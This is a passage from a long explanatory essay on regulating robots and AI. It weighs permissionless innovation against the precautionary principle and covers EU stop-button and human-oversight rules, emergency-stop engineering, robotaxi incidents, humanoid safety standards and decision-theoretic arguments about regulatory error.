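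ITIF criticised New York for making companies pay for police escorts during driverless car tests and praised California, which had let cars onto its roads with no one at the wheel. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her, stopped, then pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software. Its competitor Waymo kept operating and has reported far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers cause. ITIF chose the better model, but that model includes prior approval, the kind of requirement that ITIF elsewhere mocked as "Mother may I?" regulation. California could stop Cruise so quickly because Cruise needed a permit.

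The third case is police use of facial recognition. ITIF opposed a ban and recommended accuracy tests and strict thresholds for a match. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after a program matched his driving licence photo to a blurry image from a shop's camera. The city settled in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that police would not arrest anyone based on a match alone. That is roughly the rule ITIF would have wanted, and the police adopted it without a ban. But the change took more than four years and a lawsuit, and Detroit police had wrongly arrested other people by then.

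### Catastrophe and the superintelligence ban

Both Thierer and ITIF make exceptions. ITIF accepted precaution for nuclear power "because the risk of getting it wrong can be catastrophic". Thierer's 2022 essay reserved the severest controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thought autonomous weapons already met this test. ITIF had listed a ban on those weapons among the policies it considered unwise, partly because a ban would slow research with civilian uses.

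Thierer's test is hard to apply because of the word "or". If one of those features is enough, superintelligence qualifies because extinction is irreversible, but so do cars, because they threaten life and limb. If all of them are required, hardly anything qualifies. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes his view more narrowly, saying that experimentation proceeds unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat". Under that version, even a very large danger would not qualify if nobody could say when it would occur.

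ITIF (2026) made much the same argument when Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban "a profound mistake". He argued that the benefits of AI are already tangible while many of the worst risks "remain speculative", and that safety research should proceed alongside more capable systems. He added that China would not stop and that a ban would give it a strategic advantage without removing the risks.

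That argument depends heavily on the word "speculative". ITIF made its exception for nuclear power after Chernobyl had shown the danger. Anyone who waits for comparable evidence about superintelligence may get it too late to use. The argument about China is stronger, because a ban in one country would not bind the other, and the bill's call for international agreements only helps if China signs them. But a country gains nothing by building such a machine first if neither country can control it.

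### The proactionary principle

The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as a rival to the precautionary principle. More is a transhumanist, someone who wants technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. In a later version, quoted by Technology Liberation Front, he calls for protecting the freedom to innovate "while thinking and planning intelligently for collateral effects". Thierer treats the proactionary principle, ITIF's innovation principle and permissionless innovation as names for one idea.

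Permissionless innovation and More's proactionary principle both put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. But permissionless innovation is a legal default, so 1X can ship its robot if nobody has decided whether to restrict it. More was describing how to make that kind of decision. He wanted people to forecast side effects, count the benefits that would be lost under a restriction, and judge risks from technology by the same standard as risks from nature, such as disease. He also wanted any restriction to be proportionate, and the people who imposed it to review it later.

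Much of this overlaps with the European Commission's six tests. The two differ mainly when the odds are unknown. The Commission lets officials act on reasonable grounds for concern, while More would consider a restriction only if the harm is both severe and significantly probable. Because the dangers of superintelligence have no reliable probability, Gardiner's rule would restrict it and More's would not.

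### A caricature of precaution?

Rosner and Bakir (2021), in *Governing Philosophies in Technology Policy*, accused defenders of permissionless innovation of attacking a straw man. According to Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, they objected to language that makes precaution sound like hatred of machines, and to the idea that society must choose between innovation and regulation. Their counterexample was the European Union's draft AI law, which banned a few practices, such as harmful subliminal manipulation, but left many other systems to voluntary codes of conduct and transparency, measures that Thierer's side also recommends.

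The charge is partly fair, because ITIF defined the precautionary principle in its strong form, as a demand that developers prove their technology harmless, and then used that definition to argue against rules as mild as human review of automated decisions. The weak form requires officials to count costs, as ITIF wants them to. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* tries to reconcile the weak forms of the two principles mathematically.

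Still, some legislators do propose the strong form. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quoted a Hawaii bill on AI that "shifts the burden of proof" to innovators, and the Sanders bill goes further. Thierer has also never opposed all regulation. In 2014 he allowed that robots might need "some preemptive rules", and in 2022 he acknowledged that there are many hybrids between the two extremes. He argues that the default still matters because it determines which side prevails when evidence is missing.

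### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana wrote that default into law with its *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which the governor signed on 16 April. The act protects the private ownership and lawful use of "computational resources", which include hardware, software, algorithms and sensors. Any state or local restriction that infringes this right must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) explained that this is strict scrutiny, the test American courts apply to limits on free speech, and that governments seldom pass it.

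Supporters like the Act for reversing the burden of proof. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* praised a similar bill because it "flips that burden onto the government". That bill did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

So far the disputes in Montana have been about land. After a company proposed a 5,000-acre data centre in Yellowstone County, more than 7,000 people signed a petition to put such projects to a county vote. "We don't know what we have the power to do," the commission's chair said in *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026). Thierer complains that the precautionary principle is too vague for innovators to plan around, and here the opposite rule made planning similarly hard for officials.

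On 4 November 2026 a local company, CubCloud AI, sued the city of Missoula over a zoning change that blocks data centres. Fairbanks (2026), in *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*, reported the company's argument that a blanket restriction is not narrowly tailored to problems such as noise and pollution. The Act does let governments deal with nuisances from data centres, so the case may depend on whether the city could have limited the noise without excluding the buildings.

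The Act also has a section on AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as power plants and water systems. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". It would also have required them to test a fallback plan and review it every year. Legislators removed these requirements before the bill passed, but Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still describes the Act as "requiring shutdowns".

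The remaining duty in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) is to write a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system". The section sets no deadline and no penalty. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one the legislators cited as ISO/IEC 4200, apparently meaning 42001. The duty applies only if the AI makes, or substantially influences, a "consequential decision", which the Act never defines. Systems that perform "a narrow procedural task" are exempt, and a dam operator might argue that opening the gates is such a task. Even if that argument failed, the operator could, under the Act, put an AI system in control of the gates before writing the policy, and would not have to install an off switch.

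## The case for allowing robots on condition that people can stop them

People who take the middle position accept the precautionary principle but think it should require people to keep control of robots rather than forgo them. A company could sell a robot without first proving it harmless, provided that people can stop it. A missed danger would then do less damage, because someone could stop the robot soon after the trouble started. A false alarm would also do less harm, because a robot stopped for no good reason can be restarted in a minute, whereas a ban may last for years.

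A maker can also prove that its robot meets this condition. 1X cannot test everything NEO might learn to do, but its engineers can press the stop button a thousand times while the robot walks, lifts and carries, and measure what happens. Those measurements stay valid after the next software update only if nothing the robot learns can interfere with the stop. Much of the law and engineering of off switches is about keeping the stop separate from what the robot learns.

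### The European Parliament's 2017 resolution

The best-known statement of this position is the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution that members passed on 16 February 2017 by 396 votes to 123. They considered it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". They also wanted Europe to move gradually to avoid stifling innovation, and did not call for a moratorium.

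In paragraph 23, members called tests in real-life settings essential for identifying a robot's risks. They asked the European Commission for common criteria that each country could use to choose test areas, "in compliance with the precautionary principle". The principle therefore helps decide where a company may test its robot. Thierer also thinks people learn to make machines safe by using them, but under paragraph 23 an official would choose the test areas first. Paragraph 7 applies the principle again when a robot moves from the laboratory to the market, which should happen only after "appropriate safety evaluations".

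Members annexed a charter with a code of conduct for robotics engineers. Its clause on precaution follows the weak form of the principle, under which engineers should anticipate how their research might affect safety and take proportionate precautions, while encouraging progress. Under another clause, research should normally expose people to no more risk than ordinary life does, which still allows risks comparable to those of using stairs or being in traffic.

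The code also calls reversibility "a necessary condition of controllability". A robot should have a model of which actions it can undo and how, so that its user can return to the point before something went wrong. A robot can move plates it has put in the wrong cupboard, but it cannot undo a spill of boiling water. A designer might infer that a robot may take reversible actions unasked but should get permission before taking irreversible ones. That rule would suit the precautionary principle's concern with irreversible harm. However, the robot would have to classify each action in advance, and carrying a full kettle across a kitchen can cause irreversible harm if a toddler runs into the robot.

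Under the charter's "licence for designers", designers should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" that are "consistent with reasonable design objectives". The qualification is sensible, since some machines are dangerous to switch off, but it would also give a manufacturer an excuse to leave the switch out. Under the same document, designers should also get a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before they test a robot in a real environment.

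None of this was binding. Members described the code as voluntary, and the "licence" authorised nobody to do anything. The resolution was a request, because the Parliament can ask the Commission to propose a law but cannot formally propose one itself. The Commission never proposed the directive on robots that members wanted. Much of the public argument was about another suggestion, that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 specialists in AI, robotics and law signed an open letter against this in 2018, and the idea went no further. In 2022 the Commission proposed a narrower directive on liability for AI, but in 2025 it announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

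The demand for human control has been more successful and is now part of two binding European laws, although most of the new rules do not apply yet.

### Stop buttons in binding law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation has the more detailed rules. A machine's stop control must take priority over its start control, and the emergency stop must work in every operating mode. After someone presses the emergency stop, the machine must stay stopped until a person releases the button, and releasing it must not restart the machine.

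The most important legal rule for robots that learn concerns the limits of their safety functions, which the manufacturer sets in its risk assessment. After that, neither an operator nor the machine itself may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A warehouse robot may therefore learn a quicker route between the shelves, but it may not learn to exceed its speed limit near people.

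Self-driving machines need a remote supervisor where the risks call for one. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or send it to a safe position, and must be able to see where it is working, directly or by camera, to do so. The machine must not run when the supervisory function is off. The manufacturer must also make it possible to keep data on the software's safety decisions for a year, solely so that the authorities can check whether the machine complies.

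Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is broader and vaguer. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, including software that doesn't control a machine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to override its output and interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. It is easy to build a stop button for a program that ranks job applicants, but its safe state is less obvious. The applicants still need an answer, so stopping is safe only if a person can take over. It is harder to say whether people could switch off a much more capable AI system.

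Article 14 was due to apply to many systems from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, lawmakers postponed it through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now as follows:

| Rule | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Machines, including industrial robots | From 20 January 2027 |
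| Article 14, for listed uses | AI in areas such as hiring and border control | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, for regulated products | AI in products such as lifts and medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements for machinery | High-risk AI in machines | By 2 August 2028 |

The last row exists because the Omnibus removed machinery from Article 14's direct scope and instead requires the Commission to add comparable requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows European rules on workplace risks, explains that lawmakers meant to reorganise the obligations rather than drop them, but the effect depends on what the Commission writes. For up to 18 months, factory robots may come under the Machinery Regulation without those additions. This delay matters less than it might because the regulation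 already requires most machines to have an emergency stop. It also requires machines that learn, where relevant, to tell their operators what they are about to do and why.

A bigger gap is the exemption for older systems. The AI Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. The European Union's lawmakers explained in the Omnibus that selling a single unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same model. A company that sells the first unit of a new surgical robot in July 2028 could therefore keep selling that design for years without meeting Article 14, although medical device law would still apply. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

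### How an emergency stop works

The international electrical standard for machinery, IEC 60204-1, divides stops into three categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once and leaves the rest to brakes and friction.
- Category 1 uses the motors to slow the machine under control, then cuts the power once it is still.
- Category 2 also slows the machine under control but keeps the power on, so that it can hold its position.

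An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, since a machine that still has power might move again.

Universal Robots' *UR10e User Manual* (2021) describes all three stop categories on one 33-kilogram arm. Pressing the emergency button triggers a category 1 stop. A separate safety device, such as a sensor that detects someone coming close, triggers a category 2 stop, after which the arm can quickly resume work. If the safety system finds a fault in itself, or the arm exceeds a safety limit, the arm makes a category 0 stop. A controlled stop is gentler but needs working motors and electronics, so the arm uses category 0, which needs neither, when they may not be working.

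The emergency stop must not depend on the ordinary control software, because that software may be what has failed. A program stuck in a loop, for example, may never register the press. In the traditional design, the button is therefore part of an electrical circuit whose current keeps the motors connected to their power supply. Pressing the button forces its contacts apart, which stops the current and cuts power to the motors. A severed cable has the same effect, so this common fault stops the machine instead of disabling its emergency stop. The robot arm's brakes also engage when power is lost, because springs press them shut and electricity is needed to hold them open.

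Older editions of the electrical standard required a category 0 emergency stop to be hard-wired, without software. Newer editions permit safety software, but only if engineers have tested it to a stated level of reliability, separately from the program that plans the arm's movements. Universal Robots puts the failure rate of its emergency stop at 1.3 dangerous failures per ten million hours, or about one in 880 years of continuous running. If the owner adds a neural network so that the arm can pack boxes, this rate should not change, because the network is not part of the stop function.

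### One arm from button press to standstill

The IRB 760, made by the Swiss-Swedish company ABB, is a large robot arm for stacking goods on pallets. One version lifts 450 kilograms and reaches 3.2 metres. ABB's *Product specification* (2021) gives the robot's stopping times and distances in the worst case, with the arm fully stretched out, fully loaded and moving at top speed.

Suppose the arm is swinging round its base when a worker presses the button. The contacts open and the motors lose power, but the arm doesn't start to slow until springs close the brakes a moment later. ABB's *Product specification* (2023) for a smaller arm, the IRB 1090, says that a joint which is speeding up when the stop begins will keep speeding up during this delay. The IRB 760 comes to rest after 0.75 seconds, by which time it has turned another 32.9 degrees. At a radius of 3.2 metres, the tip has travelled 3.2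 × 32.9 × π/180, or about 1.8 metres.

| Type of stop | Time to standstill | Further turn | Distance at the tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop (category 0) | 0.75 s | 32.9° | 1.8 m |
| Mains power failure | 0.80 s | 37.8° | 2.1 m |
| Program stop (category 1) | 1.19 s | 54.3° | 3.0 m |

The arm travels over a metre further in a controlled stop (category 1) than in an emergency stop (category 0), which cuts the power immediately. A colleague standing 2.5 metres along the arm's path would be hit in a category 1 stop but not in a category 0 stop. Still, cutting the power immediately isn't always better. ABB's *Product specification* (2023) for another arm, the CRB 1300, notes that a category 1 stop strays less from the programmed path. The distance of a category 0 stop can also vary with the state of the brakes and the friction in the joints. With 450 kilograms on the end of the arm, an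 engineer might reasonably accept a longer stop to keep the arm on a known path.

The worker's reaction is the slowest part of the process. If the arm slows evenly in the category 0 stop, its tip must have been moving at about 4.9 metres per second when the stop began. If a worker needs one second to notice the danger and hit the button, the load travels nearly five metres before the stop starts. The button is therefore useless to anyone already in the arm's way. The Machinery Regulation accordingly treats emergency stops as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them".

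The main protection comes from fences and from sensors that stop the robot arm when someone approaches. A sensor has to detect people far enough away for the arm to stop in time. Anyone who wants to allow robots on condition that people can stop them should therefore require both a stop button and a robot that stops by itself when people have no time to react.

### The 2025 revision of the robot standard

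ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, follows the same reasoning. Matthias Umbreit, an engineer who sits on standards committees for robot safety, described its February 2025 revision in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The previous edition, from 2011, generally required the same level of reliability for every safety function. The new one sets a separate default for each, with a higher one for the automatic protective stop than for the emergency stop. On the usual scale, the protective stop must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours, while the emergency stop may fail up to three times as often. The higher default for the protective stop makes sense because people rely on it every day.

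The revision also adds a "normal stop" for occasions such as the end of a shift, which must work safely and not drop the load. This should discourage workers from using the emergency button as an ordinary off switch. Weak robots that pose no significant hazard get lighter requirements. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) includes safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and distance. A robot can meet such a limit by moving more slowly. Since braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, the ABB arm at half speed would need around half a metre to stop instead of 1.8 metres.

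On 7 September 2026 the EU formally recognized the revised standard under its existing machinery directive. A manufacturer that follows the standard can now presume that its robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers. But the standard's published scope, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes several cases in which stopping a robot is harder: consumer products, healthcare robots, the hazards of moving around on a mobile base, and any place open to the public.

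### Robots that fall and implants that must keep running

A factory arm is bolted to the floor, so cutting its power usually leaves it safe. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep making small corrections, so it falls when it loses power. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a stiff pole, its head would hit the floor at about seven metres per second, which is faster than the tip of the ABB arm moves at full speed. A robot that crumpled at the knees would land more gently, but it would probably still injure a child underneath it.

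A category 1 stop could solve the problem by letting a legged robot kneel or sit down before the power goes off. The Machinery Regulation allows this, since an emergency stop must act "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks" and may trigger protective movements. But the robot needs sensors and control software to keep its balance as it kneels, and an emergency stop is supposed to work even when the control software has failed.

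A few measures can reduce this problem, but none solves it completely. Engineers can turn the balance program into safety software and test it to the same standard as the rest of the stop function, which is difficult if the program is a neural network. They can make the robot light and soft, so that a fall does little damage. They can give it wheels and a broad base, but then it can't climb stairs. Or the owner can keep people farther from the robot than its height, which works in a warehouse but is impractical in a kitchen.

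Switching off a medical implant may be the worst outcome for the patient. In paragraph 39 of the 2017 resolution, the European Parliament warned that someone might hack a device inside a person's body and switch it off or wipe its memory, which could in extreme cases kill the patient. Six months later, the US Food and Drug Administration announced a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers because an attacker within radio range could have altered their settings. While the update was loading, each pacemaker ran in a backup mode at a fixed 67 beats per minute. A pacemaker's safe state is therefore to keep working in a simpler mode rather than being switched off, and a kill switch that any bystander could reach would make it more dangerous.

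Members also foresaw that an implant could stop working more slowly, if its supplier no longer maintained it. In paragraph 38 they proposed that independent bodies hold the source code and designs of vital implants, so that somebody else could take over the maintenance. Second Sight, an American company, discontinued its retinal implant in 2019 and nearly collapsed the next year. More than 350 people had its devices in their eyes and could no longer count on repairs. An off switch would not have helped them, because they needed someone to keep the implants working.

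### The Cruise car and the San Francisco power cut

Cars on public roads come under road traffic and vehicle law, not the Machinery Regulation, but they pose the same problem because their safe state depends on where they are and what has just happened. In the San Francisco accident of October 2023, the Cruise car stopped after hitting the woman but then moved again, which caused the worst of what followed.

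Cruise programmed its cars to pull over after some collisions because this is often safer than standing in a traffic lane, where a car can cause a second crash. The engineering firm Exponent examined the car's data and found that the software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying put. The woman's legs were in view of a side camera the whole time, but the software did not identify them as part of a person. The recall changed the software to keep the car still after this kind of collision.

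A stricter rule would have prevented the dragging. It would require a car that has hit anything to stay where it is until a person has looked at the camera images. It would also leave more cars standing in traffic after harmless bumps. The Machinery Regulation is less strict. A person has to restart a machine after an emergency stop, but after other stops a machine in automatic mode may restart itself if this creates no hazard. Cruise's engineers presumably thought that pulling over met a similar condition.

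In the other San Francisco case, robotaxis stopped too much. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had programmed its robotaxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to Waymo's staff for confirmation that they could go. With so many lights out, the requests piled up and staff answered late, so cars waited in the street, some in the middle of junctions. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

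Each of those cars stopped in uncertain situations and requested human guidance, as a cautious designer would want. One stationary car is a nuisance, but dozens in the same few streets can block a fire engine. The cars met the condition that people can stop them, but the city lacked a quick way to get them moving again.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. This reduces human confirmation, the opposite of what the 2017 resolution would suggest, but it was probably the right repair. A rule that makes every machine wait for a person works only if there are enough people to respond when all the machines need confirmation at once. The Machinery Regulation's ban on running without supervision would likewise leave robots stranded in a warehouse whose network failed, although they would seldom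 delay an ambulance there.

A California law has since addressed part of the problem. Since July 2026, emergency officials have been able to tell a robotaxi company to clear an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Under the law, moving a machine out of the way counts as a form of control, as stopping it does.

### Safety standards for humanoid robots

Safety standards for humanoids still lag behind their use. BSI, the British standards body, published a proposal for a new ISO standard on robots that must actively keep their balance. According to the proposal, companies were already using these robots, although no safety standard existed for them. The standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 omits the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, does not cover industrial sites.

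The new standard, numbered 25785-1, is meant to fill that gap. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines its subject as robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". Cutting the power to such a robot may therefore itself be a hazard. In June 2026 the text was a committee draft, an early stage at which national experts still comment on the content. Novanta, a component supplier, takes part in the drafting. Its *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* gives July 2025 as the start of the work and three years as its length, so the standard should appear around mid-2028 if the committee keeps to its schedule.

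The committee also has to settle questions that never arose for robot arms on fixed bases, such as how hard a push a robot should withstand and how it should fall if pushed harder. A study group at the engineering association IEEE spent 18 months on these gaps. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, the group called for numerical measures of stability, with tests for them, and for work on predicting the risk of falls and on how robots respond to them. Prather, a director at the standards organisation ASTM International, chaired the group. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, he described the result as a roadmap for later standards, not a standard in itself.

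Until the new standard is ready, a company can sell a humanoid for factory work in Europe, but it has to show by its own reasoning that the robot meets the Machinery Regulation. For example, it would have to convince an inspector that a robot that takes two seconds to kneel is stopping "as quickly as possible". Many companies avoid having to make this argument by keeping people away from the robot. In 2024, Agility Robotics ran its two-legged robot Digit in an American warehouse, in an area separate from the staff.

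The draft for balancing robots covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not apply to NEO. Home robots fall under ISO 13482, which dates from 2014. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. The new standard bases its requirements partly on the conditions of physical contact between people and robots, which is a sensible starting point for a home, where nobody can fence off the robot. If NEO loses power beside a sleeping dog, the dog's safety will depend mostly on how light and soft 1X has made the robot.

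## Whether the principle can weigh both kinds of error

A regulator who requires an off switch still has to decide how much risk to accept from a robot that has one. The regulator may restrict a robot that is safe or allow one that is dangerous. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the strong form of the precautionary principle cannot help with this decision, because it forbids every option.

### Sunstein's charge of paralysis

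In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) read the strong form as a demand to regulate anything that might endanger people or nature, even if the evidence is weak and the rules are expensive. He objected that regulation creates such dangers too. His objection applies to NEO, 1X's home robot. If 1X sells NEO, the robot may scald a toddler. If a regulator bans it, a frail person may fall while carrying laundry that NEO would have carried. If the regulator allows only a weaker model, that model may be unable to hold up someone who stumbles. Every option puts somebody's health at risk, so the strong form rules them all out and, in Sunstein's words, "leads in no direction at all".

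Drug trials pose the same problem. The philosopher Martin Peterson, who also rejects the principle as a guide to action, began *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (2007) with a London trial in which six healthy volunteers became critically ill after receiving a new antibody. A ban on first tests in humans would have spared them, but it would also have kept new medicines from later patients.

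Sunstein argued that the principle is popular because people overlook some risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, so an injury caused by a robot seems worse than one a robot would have prevented. They fear dangers that come easily to mind and neglect how unlikely some of them are. They also tend to believe that nature is benign and that new technology is the main threat to health. These habits don't always favour a ban, because once people own home robots, losing them would feel like a loss too.

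Defenders of the strong form can reply that it was never meant to apply to the regulator, since the Wingspread statement puts the burden of proof on 1X and not on the official who stops 1X. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle* (Sachs, 2011) defended this burden-shifting, using as its main example chemicals, for which American law at the time required no routine risk assessment. On this reading, the strong form requires regulators to keep NEO off the market until 1X has proved it safe. It reaches that result by leaving the owner's fall on the stairs out of the calculation. Sunstein's charge of paralysis then fails, but his complaint that the principle considers only some of the risks still holds.

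Sunstein accepted the weak form of the principle, calling it a truism but a useful one, because nearly a fifth of Americans in one poll wanted no costly steps against global warming until people were sure it was a problem. He thought the main task was to match the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence a restriction. He also found the European Commission's six tests mostly sensible, but disliked its ranking of health above economic considerations. He argued that a tiny improvement in health would not justify an enormous expense, and that large expenses can themselves damage health.

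### Peterson's incoherence theorem

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, set out to prove that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may end in a fatal outcome. He offered two theorems. The more general one has four premises, which Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, set out as follows:

- **Precaution:** if two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, choose the other, unless the risk is negligible.
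- **Archimedes:** if a mediocre outcome becomes more likely relative to a better one, and neither is fatal, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- **Dominance:** if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
- **Total order:** preferences cover every pair of acts, never run both ways and never go round in a circle.

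The conflict is mainly between the first two premises. Suppose 1X slows NEO down, so that it finishes fewer chores but is less likely to kill anyone. Under the Archimedes premise, some reduction in the risk of death would make the slow robot and the fast one equally good. Under the precaution premise, the slow robot is better whenever it is sufficiently less likely to kill, no matter how many chores it leaves undone. The slow robot cannot be both better than the fast one and only equally good. Peterson kept the other premises and gave up precaution as a rule for choosing between acts, though he thought it could still guide beliefs.

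Boyer-Kassem, also a philosopher, accepted the proof's logic but disputed its premises. He pointed out that Peterson had introduced the Archimedes premise specifically for this proof. Anyone who believes in the precautionary principle already thinks that some outcomes are too bad for ordinary benefits to offset, and so would reject that premise. He also reported the philosopher Daniel Steel's objection that nothing can "exactly" make up for anything when the likelihoods are as rough as "not very likely". Boyer-Kassem thought Peterson could answer this by supposing that someone could, in theory, measure the likelihoods more finely.

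His second objection was that the precaution premise ranks acts only by the probability of their most likely fatal outcome. A team repairing a leak at a nuclear plant might have two methods. One kills the team if a certain valve fails, which has a 10% chance. The other kills them if any one of five devices explodes, and each has a 6% chance of being the one that does. The second method is three times as dangerous, with a 30% chance of death, but a team following Peterson's premise would compare 10% with 6% and choose it.

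Boyer-Kassem also objected that Peterson's proof needs a complete list of possible outcomes. Nobody foresaw some of the worst harms, such as the damage that refrigerant gases did to the ozone layer, and advanced AI could well produce similar surprises.

The two men continued the argument in the same journal. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, noted that his critic had not questioned the theorem's validity. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, stood by his objections. He seems to be right about the repair team, and defenders of precaution could fix that fault by adding up the chances of death. Rejecting the Archimedes premise is harder for them to defend, because if no ordinary benefit can ever make up for a noticeable rise in the risk of death, a city would have to ban most cars. A strong form of the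 principle can be consistent, but only for people willing to refuse such trade-offs altogether.

### Kaivanto's reconciliation

The economist Kim Kaivanto starts from the weak form of the precautionary principle, which allows trade-offs. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, he argues that it is compatible with a weak innovation principle, which requires lawmakers to count the benefits lost when they restrict a new technology. Those benefits are what a false alarm would sacrifice. The weak precautionary principle is mainly about missed dangers, but it also requires officials to count the losses a restriction would cause. An official who follows either principle properly therefore needs to estimate both the harm from a missed danger and the loss from a false alarm.

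Kaivanto borrowed his mathematics from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar operators who had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise. An operator who fears a missed bomber more than a wasted flight should sound the alarm at a fainter blip. Similarly, an official should restrict a technology on weaker evidence if a missed danger would cost much more than a false alarm. Kaivanto compares the expected costs of the two errors:

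- If a false alarm would cost very little compared with a missed danger, the official should restrict the technology now (a red light).
- If it would cost far more, the official should allow it now (a green light).
- In between, the official should wait and monitor (an amber light).

The width of the amber range depends partly on how well scientists can tell safe technologies from harmful ones. If they cannot tell them apart at all, the amber range disappears and the official should avoid the error with the larger expected loss. Kaivanto thinks this helps explain polarisation. People who don't trust the scientists see no reason to wait for their results, so each group calls for a red or green light according to its own view of the losses.

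This reconciliation does not work for the strong forms of the two principles. Someone who gives infinite weight to any risk to life will never approve a technology, while giving infinite weight to lost innovation means never blocking one. Kaivanto puts ITIF's innovation principle in the second group. He is also wary of the version promoted by European industry, which requires lawmakers to "fully" assess and address any impact on innovation. That could mean either counting all the harms to innovation or preventing them.

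Even the weak forms leave much undecided. Kaivanto recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product briefly and on a small scale while a regulator watches. But in a later revision of *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, he concluded that general-purpose AI models are ill-suited to sandboxes because they have so many uses that nobody can credibly estimate the cost of a mistaken decision. This is a bigger problem than he suggests, since his method depends on those costs. For a delivery robot, a city can estimate them from accident records and delivery prices. For a frontier model, the two sides would agree on the method and then dispute every figure. The weak form also doesn't say who must supply the figures, so the dispute about the burden of proof returns.

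### One robot, two errors and a threshold

Suppose a city has to decide whether to allow a new robot. If the robot is safe, the city gains a benefit *B* of 10. If it is harmful, the city suffers a loss *H* of 990. A ban is worth 0 in either case. If *p* is the chance that the robot is harmful, allowing it is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH* on average. That is less than zero, and a ban is therefore better, when

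*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*) = 10 / 1,000 = 1%.

So the city should ban a robot that is 98% likely to be safe, since the harm would be 99 times as large as the benefit. The rule does not always favour a ban, because if the harm were only 10, the city should allow the robot unless it was more likely than not to be harmful. As *H* grows without limit, the threshold falls towards zero, which is the strong form of the precautionary principle. Kaivanto uses the same threshold rule for the case where scientists cannot tell safe robots from harmful ones. The expected loss from a false alarm is (1 − *p*)*B* and that from a missed danger is *pH*, and the two are equal at the threshold.

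An off switch reduces *H*. If it prevents 90% of the harm, the loss falls from 990 to 99 and the threshold rises to 10/109, or about 9.2%. The city could then accept a robot about nine times as likely to be harmful. But the switch must work while the robot is doing harm, and the fault that makes a robot dangerous may also disable its switch. The table gives the threshold for switches that prevent 90% of the harm when they work.

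| How often the switch works when the robot is harmful | Expected loss from a harmful robot | The city should ban the robot if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Never, or there is no switch | 990 | 1.0% |
| Half the time | 544.5 | 1.8% |
| Nine times in ten | 188.1 | 5.0% |
| Always | 99 | 9.2% |

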